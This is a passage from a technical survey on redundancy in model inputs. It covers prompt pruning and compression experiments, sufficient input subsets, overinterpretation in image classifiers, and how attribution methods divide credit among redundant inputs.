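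Each model also received the prompts shortened for the other five, which made 30 pairings at each temperature. At temperature zero, 22 gave usable output and eight reproduced the original output exactly. Very short prompts transferred badly. The 29-token prompt for Llama-3.3-70B had an average accuracy below one half in other models, and no other model could use the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B. The prompt for Gemma-2-9B was about 90 tokens long and averaged 96.7%. A word that one model can do without may therefore be necessary for another. Some of the deleted text repeated information elsewhere in the prompt, but some was probably information that one model could supply from its training and another could not.

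### Pruned prompts that score higher

Deleting words can improve a prompt. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) pruned a well-known instruction that asks a model to reason step by step to be sure of getting the right answer. With the full instruction, OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 81.5% of the arithmetic problems in the MultiArith test set. With the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", it solved 86.7%. With no instruction, it solved 17.7%.

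Most of their experiments prune few-shot prompts. The simpler of their two main methods tries deleting each token in the prompt from left to right. It accepts a deletion if accuracy on 200 held-out examples rises, or stays within a few percent of the best so far, and it repeats the pass until it can't delete any more tokens. The other method, which is evolutionary, makes copies of the prompt, deletes one to four random tokens from each, keeps the copies that work best and repeats the process with those. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six classification tasks.

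| Prompt | One-shot | Four-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Pruned from left to right | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Pruned by evolutionary search | 77.5% | 81.3% |

The one-shot prompts lost more than half of their length under either method. Accuracy gains were very uneven. With evolutionary search, accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones rose from 66.7% to 86.5%, but on movie-review sentiment it rose only from 95.9% to 96.2%. Unlike ddmin, these experiments let individual outputs change as long as more of them are correct. Some of the deleted words were therefore worse than redundant, since they had been lowering the model's accuracy.

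Yet the same model could be very sensitive to details of format. Wang and colleagues repeated the evolutionary search with three templates that differed only in features such as separators, spacing and minor wording. On SNLI, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%.

The order of deletion mattered too. Several runs of a purely greedy search, with random deletion orders, ended at different prompts with clearly different accuracies. Whether a token is worth keeping depends on which others have already been deleted, so no fixed importance ranking can fully guide pruning.

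Wang and colleagues also tested whether importance scores could guide the pruning. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 200 examples, they computed one score per token with each of several gradient and attention methods, then deleted more and more tokens according to these scores. Accuracy fluctuated irregularly, whereas it should have risen to a peak and then fallen if the scores were a good guide. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the best prompt found this way reached 35.7% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for left-to-right pruning.

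They conclude that attribution methods fail at this task, but the gap was smaller on movie-review sentiment, where the best accuracies were 66.8% and 68.1%, and the two approaches tied at 75.9% on subjectivity. They also computed the scores only once, whereas Feng and colleagues recomputed theirs after every deletion. Some of the failure may therefore have occurred because the scores became outdated as the prompt changed, not because they were wrong for the full prompt.

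### Where compression does harm

Commercial providers charge by the token, so engineers have studied how to compress prompts to save money. Their studies provide more evidence about how much of a prompt is redundant.

In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. The new prompts averaged between 4% and 25% of the original length, depending on the model and the method. Answers to the new prompts had an average BERTScore of 0.88 to 0.90 against the original answers. BERTScore compares two texts using the embeddings of their words, and identical texts score 1. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) used word lists instead of a neural model to cut the tokens in prompts for GPT-4o-mini by about 30%, with a BERTScore of 0.91.

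A score of 0.9 is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated answers would score. The 60 prompts may also contain more padding than most people's prompts, because language models wrote them and were asked to make them long. And rewriting can pack information into new words, so drastically shortening a prompt by rewriting it doesn't show that the same share of the original could be deleted.

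The two kinds of experiment also give conflicting results on model size. In the deletion experiments of Alfageeh and colleagues, larger models generally tolerated more deletion, although Gemma-2-9B tolerated more than Mistral-Small-24B. Juston and colleagues found the reverse. With the same rewriting method, prompts shrank to 4% of their original length for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and to 19% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

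Compression hurts performance most when a task depends on details that the compressor treats as unimportant. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) cut long prompts from an average of 10,300 tokens to 3,000 with LLMLingua-2, a trained compressor. Accuracy at counting passages, which was already below 20%, fell below 4.5%. Accuracy at finding the right passage sometimes dropped below 50%, because the compressor removed the paragraph numbers that the task relies on. On two classification tasks, performance fell by up to 52%. Compression helped most when the full prompt was too long for the model to process.

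*Compression Method Matters* (2026) attributes such differences to whether the instruction survives. Keeping only the first 30% of a typical prompt from MBPP, a set of programming exercises, leaves nine tokens. Eight of them are the preamble, and almost all of the task description is gone. The same cut leaves most of the function signature in a typical prompt from HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, so the model still has a good clue about what to write. On this account, models give longer answers when too little of the instruction survives. The paper weights each part of a prompt by importance, but it assumes those weights rather than measuring them.

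*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) deleted whole classes of words from questions. The table gives two models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and the maximum answer length.

| What remains of the question | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Answer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90.8% | 89.8% | 400 tokens |
| No determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" or modal verbs | 82.8% | 74.4% | 300 tokens |
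| Only nouns, verbs and numbers | 41.5% | 22.1% | 200 tokens |
| Only nouns and numbers | 18.9% | 5.8% | 150 tokens |

Small words often determine which calculation a question requires. Keeping only the nouns, verbs and numbers in "Ann has 3 more apples than Tom" leaves "Ann has 3 apples Tom", which no longer states the comparison. The shrinking answer limit probably also explains part of the decline, since a model that needs 250 tokens for its working can't finish in 200.

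Adeyemi and colleagues found that even the mildest deletion often failed to save money. Averaged over five benchmarks, it shortened GPT-5.4's input by 15.3 tokens, but the answers grew by 18.0. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the total cost rose by 15.4%. Costs rose less for two Claude models and fell by 2.6% for GPT-4o.

These losses are compatible with ddmin's large deletions because a search can test many fragments and needs only one that works, while a fixed rule produces a single fragment without testing it. A long prompt may therefore contain a short fragment that is enough to produce the original output, even if most fragments of the same length fail.

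### Replacing words: prunable, filler and key tokens

Deleting a token changes the information in the prompt, but it also moves every later token forward and puts the deleted token's two neighbors side by side. Replacing the token with another one leaves the rest in their original positions.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, compared the two operations, mainly on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. As prompts, they used natural text from Wikipedia and machine-generated strings of ten tokens that look like gibberish to a person but make the model write the same continuation.

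They first deleted tokens for as long as the model still produced exactly the same continuation. They call the tokens that can be deleted "prunable", and about a fifth of the tokens in the machine-generated prompts were prunable. Natural prompts had far more. Over 99.5% of them could be shortened, by an average of 23.8 tokens out of 39.0. One natural prompt ended with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia continued it with "of which would come from the Treasury". The continuation stayed the same without "the Government for", even though those words appear to explain why the Treasury comes up.

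Next, the researchers replaced each token in the pruned machine-generated prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in turn. The substitutes that left the continuation unchanged make up the token's equivalent set. About three quarters of the tokens (76.4%) had at least one such substitute. The average set had 302.8 members but the median was only 15, because a few tokens had very large sets.

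Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish fillers from key tokens by how many substitutes each has. A filler has many, often unrelated in meaning to it or to one another, such as digits and fragments of names, whereas a key token has few, and they tend to be related to it. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The pruned natural prompts also contained fillers and key tokens. In both kinds of prompt, almost any change to the last token altered the continuation.

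People can partly recognise the key tokens. The four researchers looked at the machine-generated prompts with their continuations and marked each token as important or replaceable. The tokens they marked as important had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others.

Fillers are hard to rank by importance. Deleting a filler changes the output, so a leave-one-out score based on deletion can rank it near the top, but replacing it with a token from its equivalent set leaves the output unchanged, so a score based on that replacement ranks it at the bottom. Both scores correctly describe what the model does. They differ because "the prompt without this token" can mean the prompt with the token deleted or with it replaced.

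A replacement score also depends on the choice of substitute. On average, 302.8 of 10,000 common tokens worked as substitutes, so a randomly chosen one preserved the continuation only about 3% of the time. Melamed and colleagues, whose work Rakotonirina and colleagues discuss, replaced tokens with one fixed "unknown" symbol and found strong effects on the output. A filler token is interchangeable with many tokens but not all, so a score that uses only one neutral replacement may make the filler look essential.

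### Reordering words

Research on word order began with models that classify text. In 2021, for example, Sinha and colleagues tested RoBERTa on scrambled sentences. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) cites this work and a study by Pham and colleagues from the same year as evidence that language models can perform tasks on scrambled sentences, and compares this to how people can read words whose letters are out of order. In other experiments from 2021, models trained on scrambled text performed about as well as ordinary ones, or better.

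These results don't carry over to every task. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their pruned natural prompts and compared the new continuations with the originals using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02, or 0.03 if the last token stayed in place, so the new continuations had almost nothing in common with the originals. This test was much stricter than the one in 2021, because a continuation can differ in any word, while a classifier choosing among a few labels can be right for many different inputs. Pruning had also removed any redundancy that might have compensated for the lost order. Shuffling tokens may also break words apart, since a token can be part of a word.

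*The Order Effect* (2025) found that shuffling the input still lowered the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). The losses were generally larger for longer inputs, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not prevent them.

The result is very different for chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested how well models could extract an answer from chains for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When the words were shuffled, accuracy was still between 62.21% and 89.67%. When random words replaced the original ones, it fell to between 0% and 2.67%, no better than with no reasoning at all. Models without special training in reasoning tolerated shuffling equally well. In one comparison, accuracy on shuffled words was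 78.33% for one model and 77.67% for the other.

In these chains, which words appeared mattered far more than their order. However, shuffled reasoning still contains every number from the original, possibly including the answer, and picking out an answer is easier than working one out. The result doesn't show that the models could solve the problems if the questions themselves were shuffled.

### Words with influence but no apparent relevance

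In the Super Bowl question, leave-one-out gave a low score to "Broncos", a word any reader would consider essential. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which a word that looks irrelevant has a large effect.

In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B is partway through a chain of thought and has just written "While they are not a". Its most likely next word is "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowers that probability to 8.5% and makes "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%.

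The researchers looked for such cases by deleting one earlier word at a time from the chain of thought. They call a word a pivot word if deleting it changes the most likely next word, and if the word the model actually wrote is the most likely one either before or after the deletion. They then showed the same model the text with the pivot word marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word. If the model answered no, they counted a contradiction between the model's behavior and its prediction about itself.

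The experiments tested two Qwen and two Gemma models on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions, and general knowledge. Depending on the model and dataset, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of the pivot words, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. The larger model in each family was not consistently better.

These rates don't necessarily mean that the models misjudge what matters to their reasoning. In the example, two words were nearly tied, so a small change was enough to reverse their order, and such a close result is hard for anyone to predict. The question was also about the exact next word, not about relevance. In a separate check of relevance, three of the researchers each reviewed 50 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had dismissed, and they judged 87% of the 150 words superfluous to the reasoning. Only one person judged each word, so there is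 no measure of how often they would have agreed.

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve accuracy by suppressing one such word. This time they looked at words in the prompt and measured their influence on the whole response:

$$\Delta_k = \bigl|L_{\setminus k} - L_{\text{full}}\bigr|.$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to its own response, and $L_{\setminus k}$ is the same average after deleting prompt word $k$. Starting with the most influential word, the method prompts the model to judge whether the response depends on each word. When the model first outputs "no", the method zeroes that word's stored keys and values, the numbers through which later tokens draw on the word directly. The model then generates a new response.

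On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B from 72.3% to 81.2%. The table compares it with other ways of choosing the word.

| Suppressed prompt word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Most influential of those the model considers necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Most influential of those the model considers irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |
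| Random choice among the other words it considers irrelevant | 75.6% | 87.0% |

Influence alone was a poor guide to which words to suppress, most likely because the most influential word was often a number needed for the calculation. The model's own judgement helped separate needed words from irrelevant ones, even though it had often failed to predict how a deletion would change the next word.

The 8.9-point gain was the best result. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gain was 3.9 points for Qwen-3.5-4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the other three models. When the researchers sampled five responses to each of 300 GSM8K questions instead of always taking the most likely words, the gain for Qwen-3.5-4B was 5.5 points. The question given to the model also included a hint that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, so it's unsurprising that most of the suppressed words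 were common ones.

Differences in method may explain why the gains seem to conflict with the finding of Adeyemi and colleagues that GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o did worse on arithmetic without function words. Adeyemi and colleagues removed all such words at once, before the model read the question. Jiang and colleagues suppressed a single word after the model had read the prompt, when later tokens could already have absorbed information from it.

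They also checked whether their choice of word depended on how they measured influence. Zeroing each word's keys and values instead of deleting the word led to the same choice on 90.3% of questions for Qwen-3.5-4B and 92.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Rankings based on different operations can therefore agree on which word to pick most of the time, though they can also disagree, as they do with fillers.

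## Inputs that contain several sufficient subsets

Searches such as ddmin return one short fragment, even when others would have worked as well. In "The film was dull and tedious", where either adjective is enough, a search that returns "dull" never reports "tedious". *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that finds sufficient input subsets, which are minimal parts of an input that yield the same decision when everything else is masked. The method keeps searching after it finds the first one. An input with more than one of these subsets contains redundant evidence.

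### Finding more than one subset

The method applies to any decision that depends on whether a score $f$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, such as "call the review negative if the probability is at least 0.85". Let $x_S$ be the input with only the features in $S$ visible and the rest masked. The method aims for a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that have no features in common and meet three conditions:

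1. Each subset is enough by itself, so $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
2. No smaller part of any $S_k$ is enough.
3. The features outside the collection, $R$, are not enough together, so $f(x_R) < \tau$.

Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the algorithm uses backward selection:

1. Mask the feature whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat with the remaining features until none is visible, and record the order.
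2. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, last masked first, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features form one sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and return to step 1 with the other features. Stop when they can't reach $\tau$ even together.

Input reduction stops as soon as the prediction changes, but backward selection continues until no features remain, because the score can fall below the threshold and recover as more features are removed. Working backward also helps with words that matter only in combination. A search that started from an empty input and added the most useful word at each step might find no gain from adding either word of such a pair alone.

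For an input of $p$ features, finding one subset takes up to $p(p+1)/2$ runs of the model, or 20,100 for a 200-word review. The number of runs needed to find $k$ subsets therefore grows as $p^2k$. The subsets, like ddmin's fragments, are only 1-minimal, so they meet the second condition approximately. The algorithm returns nothing if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, since no part of the input is then responsible for the decision.

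Carter and colleagues mask each feature with its average value. Sampling replacement values from the data changed the predictions by roughly the same amount, whereas using zeros changed them more. They also work out what the algorithm returns for two simple kinds of model. If the score is the maximum of several groups' scores and each group is enough alone, the groups are redundant (a logical "or"), and the algorithm returns each one separately. If the score is the minimum, so that all the groups are needed, it returns one subset that combines them.

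In one real example, an LSTM rated a beer review positive for aroma. The writer calls the beer's nose "phenomenal" and mentions vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, caramel and toffee. The algorithm found three separate subsets in the review, each enough for the positive rating. Masking any single word leaves at least two of them intact.

Carter and colleagues also ranked words by integrated gradients and other scores. When they took only as many top words as the subsets from backward selection contained, the words often fell well short of the threshold. The lists had to be much longer than those subsets to be sufficient. One possible reason is that a ranking can put half of one subset and half of another at the top, and the two halves may not be sufficient together.

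### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant inputs

Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "prize" together with "claim" or "click". The message "Hello, click to claim your prize" then has two minimal sufficient subsets, {prize, claim} and {prize, click}. An input feature is necessary if it is in every minimal sufficient subset, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none. So "prize" is necessary, "claim" and "click" are relevant but not necessary, and "Hello" is irrelevant.

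When an input is redundant enough, no single part of it is necessary. In "The film was dull and tedious", both adjectives are relevant but neither is necessary. If a longer review has ten negative adjectives and any five are enough, it has 252 minimal sufficient subsets. Each adjective is in half of them, so all ten are relevant and none is necessary.

These definitions refer to all the minimal sufficient subsets, but the algorithm returns only subsets that don't overlap. In the spam message it would find only one pair, perhaps "prize" and "click", because masking that pair also hides the "prize" that the other pair needs. The result would then omit "claim", although that word is relevant. In the review with ten adjectives, the algorithm would report two subsets out of 252. Carter and colleagues accept this limit to keep the search manageable and the results short enough to read. If the algorithm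 returns two or more subsets, the evidence is redundant, but words missing from the result may still be relevant.

### The smallest changes that alter a decision

One can also ask which features would have to change for the decision to change. Research on formal explanations, which uses logic to prove facts about a model, has names for both approaches. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the decision. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that "suffice to changing the prediction" if they may take other values.

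*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connects abductive and contrastive explanations through hitting sets. A hitting set for a group of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would stop it from being a hitting set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. This duality goes back to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in systems.

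In the spam message, the sufficient subsets are {prize, claim} and {prize, click}. Their minimal hitting sets, {prize} and {claim, click}, are the smallest changes that can get the message past the filter. A change that leaves some sufficient subset untouched can't alter the decision, because that subset still guarantees it. If a change touches every sufficient subset, the untouched features no longer guarantee the decision, so some choice of new values for the changed features will alter it.

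A feature is therefore necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the decision. A leave-one-out test that checks only whether the decision changes can detect necessary features but not the other relevant ones. In the review with ten adjectives, the decision does not change until six adjectives change at once, and there are 210 ways to choose those six. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the duality also means a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one.

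The duality is also useful in practice because contrastive explanations are often easier to compute. For decision trees, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a way to list them all in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree and the input. Deriving a smallest sufficient subset from contrastive explanations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice, often more quickly than searching for the subset directly.

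### Sufficient under masking, or for all values

The formal definition of sufficiency is much stricter than the one used in backward selection. An abductive explanation must guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, whereas a sufficient input subset only has to preserve the decision when the other features are set to their mask values.

In the review "The film was not dull but tedious", the word "dull" may well be enough for a "negative" verdict when every other word is masked. Restoring "not" cancels that evidence, so a subset that is sufficient under masking can stop being sufficient when more of the input is visible. By the formal definition, "dull" was never sufficient, because another position could contain "not". The proof of the duality relies on that definition and can fail for subsets that are sufficient under masking.

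The formal guarantee is stronger, but for images it may require most of the input. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, 5% of the input is about 51 pixels. For these to be sufficient in the formal sense, the model would have to assign the same label whatever the other 973 pixels contained, even if they showed a clear picture of a different object. The small subsets in the experiments below are sufficient only against a particular background.

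### Classifying images from 5% of their pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, ships and birds. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels that survived longest and set the others to zero, the average value after normalisation. They compared these pixels with a random 5%, and trained new networks on such subsets alone.

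| Training images | Test images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Full | 5%, selected | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Full | 5%, random | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| 5%, selected | 5%, selected | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| 5%, random | 5%, random | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The search selects pixels to preserve the network's own prediction, so the second row is less surprising than it looks. But the networks needed strikingly few pixels, on average 2.2% to 2.5% of an image, to reach 99% confidence. They were even slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images.

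People found little meaning in the remaining pixels. Four participants each classified 100 images that the networks had labeled correctly and with high confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, the participants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People classify full CIFAR-10 images with about 94% accuracy. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful.

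The subsets were also specific to one network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. The researchers conclude that the training data allows many different rules that work about equally well.

The original algorithm was too slow for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. An image of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion runs of the model. A faster version uses gradients to choose 100 pixels at a time, so it needs only about 900 gradient calculations. With this version, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a photograph of a giant panda,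 they included bamboo.

In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated near the borders, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their own checks on CIFAR-10 weaken that inference. The ResNet20 subsets there clustered along the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties, and they moved toward the center when ties were broken randomly. The gradient version also favored the edges on CIFAR-10, while the original algorithm with ResNet18 did not necessarily do so. When an input contains many sufficient subsets, the search method partly determines where the returned subset lies.

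### Tests on newer vision models

Small subsets of an input can still be sufficient for better models. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. The paper's tool covers different parts of an image, ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the label, and restores them in that order until the original label returns. One large ConvNeXt model needed an average of 5.0% of the image, and EVA Giant, a Transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4%. The older Inception models needed 23% to 25%.

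Kelly and colleagues suggest that the smallest subsets may be a sign of overfitting. But the two large models were also more accurate, at about 89%, compared with 80% to 84% for the Inception models. They may simply be better at classifying mostly blank images, as the paper also suggests. The size of a subset therefore reflects how well a model tolerates the mask, as well as how much evidence it uses on normal images.

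The two studies' results also differ for misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that these images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, and took this as evidence that overinterpretation harms accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found that the subsets for misclassified images were larger, by 2.6% of the image area. They required only that the original label still rank first, whereas Carter and colleagues had required a fixed level of confidence, which may account for some of the difference.

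Different models still tend to have different sufficient subsets. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for sufficient regions in a vision Transformer and a small ConvNeXt. They measured overlap as the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Regions from repeated searches on the same network had an overlap of about 0.6, while regions from the two different networks had an overlap of 0.13.

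Yet each network could make good use of the other's pixels. When the researchers kept the best 10% of pixels for the Transformer and filled in the rest from neighboring pixels, the Transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 58.8%. The ConvNeXt gave it 53.6% from the same pixels, compared with 43.9% for a random 10%. This loss is much smaller than the one Carter and colleagues saw when they passed subsets between networks, though the two studies used different measures and also treated missing pixels differently. Filling in from neighbors rebuilds a rough picture that either network can classify, while setting the missing pixels to zero leaves isolated dots.

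Similar claims exist for text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, tested language models on tasks such as finding the code that matches a written query. Raising the share of masked text from 15% to 80% changed performance by no more than about 10%, and the researchers call this overinterpretation. But they trained the models at each masking rate, and a model trained mostly on incomplete text would probably learn to use whatever remains.

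### Model fault, dataset signal or harmless redundancy

Overconfidence, which Feng and colleagues blamed for their one-word questions, could also explain why a network is 99% sure about a few scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues tested this by applying temperature scaling to their CIFAR-10 networks. The average sufficient subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached 99% confidence. Even with the corrected confidences, the subsets were far too small for people to recognise much in them.

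Their main argument is that the pixels carry a real statistical signal from the dataset, with information about the class that a network can learn and apply to new images. New networks trained only on the selected pixels classified the selected pixels of new images almost as well as ordinary networks classify whole images. Overconfidence on unfamiliar input can't explain this result, because the new networks had been trained on sparse pixels.

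It doesn't show where that information comes from. Someone who has seen a whole photograph could cover most of it, always leaving part of the top row visible for cats and part of the bottom row for dogs. A second person could soon name the animal from the position of the uncovered part, even if the visible pixels were useless. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines this problem formally. A selection method leaks the label if knowing that it selected these features changes the probability of the label beyond what their values already imply.

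To guard against such leaks, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network predicted, not the true class, so that the selection would not reveal the right answer for misclassified images. But the selection could still reveal the prediction, which was right for more than nine images in ten. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations built around a predicted class can make that class seem more likely than it is.

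The results for different pairs of networks suggest that this happened. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained and tested only on 5% subsets of the pixels, listed by the network that selected them.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
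| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Accuracy depends more on the network that selected the pixels than on the one that learned from them. A ResNet20 given whole images scores 92.52%, but one given only 5% of each image's pixels scores 94.88% if a ResNet18 selected them. The selected pixels can't contain more information about the class than the full image, so the selection most likely passes on the stronger ResNet18's prediction.

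Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how much class information can leak through the positions of selected pixels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the positions of the pixels that a scoring method ranked highly, not their colors. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. Their masks came from integrated gradients and a related method, so the figure doesn't measure the leak in backward selection. Running the same test on the 5% subsets would measure it.

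Random pixels avoid the leak, because a random choice reveals nothing about the class. New networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing, and that signal must come from the pixels themselves. The higher accuracy with selected pixels, 92% to 95%, could come from better pixels, the leak or both.

On ImageNet, the gap is much smaller. A newly trained Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on selected pixels and 64.5% on a random 10% of pixels, compared with 77.2% for the standard network on full images. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five guesses, random pixels did better than selected ones, by 85.4% to 83.7%. Ordinary redundancy accounts for much of this, because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors and about 8,900 pixels spread evenly over a photograph still form a coarse picture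 of it.

Redundancy of this kind, like the three sufficient subsets in the beer review, is not a defect and may even help. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) reports that networks that use more evidence to make predictions are more accurate. Carter and colleagues found that averaging five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy from 95.17% to 96.07% and made the sufficient subsets larger. They suggest that the subsets grew because the average needs evidence from several networks at once, and each network relies on different pixels.

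A sufficient subset causes harm when it works only within one dataset. Bamboo is a useful clue in a collection where most pandas appear beside it, but it would mislead a network shown an empty bamboo grove. Retraining on the same dataset can't reveal this problem, because the test images share the same coincidences. Retraining also can't show that a network relies on the selected pixels when it sees a whole image. The retrained ResNet20 scored only 21.0% on full images, although these were as unfamiliar to it as sparse dots are to an ordinary network.

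An experiment with input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, gives some evidence that small sufficient subsets are harmful. Dropout made the sufficient subsets larger. ResNet20's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on normal CIFAR-10 images but rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on images with blur, noise and other damage. The original network may have relied on small groups of pixels that damage easily destroys, but training on incomplete images could also have made the new network more robust for other reasons.

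## How scoring methods divide credit among redundant inputs

If an input contains several sufficient subsets, a scoring method has to divide the credit for one output among parts that could each have produced it. The methods do this very differently, as a model with three on/off inputs shows:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3.$$

Each input is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the OR is 1 when at least one of its two inputs is present. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be two passages that state the same fact, and $x_3$ could be a passage that states a less important fact. The output is 1 when all three are present.

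| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each input alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out gives $x_1$ a score of zero because $x_2$ keeps the OR true when $x_1$ is removed, and $x_2$ gets zero for the same reason. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.4, so 0.6 of the output is not assigned to any input. The Shapley value credits whichever copy comes first in a random order, and each comes first half the time, so the two copies split the credit equally. Four of the five methods rank $x_3$ highest, although the fact repeated in $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributes more to the output.

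The two gradient methods need a formula for the OR that also works between 0 and 1, so the table uses $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The output's slope with respect to $x_1$ is then $0.6(1 - x_2)$, which is zero when $x_2 = 1$. On the straight path from zero, both inputs equal $t$, so the slope is $0.6(1-t)$ and averages 0.3.

That even split depends on the formula. The expression $x_1 + x_2 - x_1^2x_2$ gives the same result for every combination of zeros and ones, but integrated gradients assigns 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. A neural network could learn either version, so two networks that respond identically whenever someone removes or restores an input can get different integrated gradients.

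### Adding a copy can reverse the ranking

Without $x_2$, the model is $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_3$, and all five methods give $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and $x_3$ a score of 0.4. Adding $x_2$ leaves the output at 1, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ drops to 0.3, so $x_3$ ranks first. The leave-one-out score of $x_1$ drops to zero.

With $k$ copies of the first fact, each copy has a $1/k$ chance of preceding the others in a random ordering, so its Shapley value is $0.6/k$. Three copies get 0.2 each and ten get 0.06 each. An engineer who discards every input that scores below 0.1 would discard all ten copies and lose 0.6 of the output. Leave-one-out gives every copy a score of zero when there are two or more.

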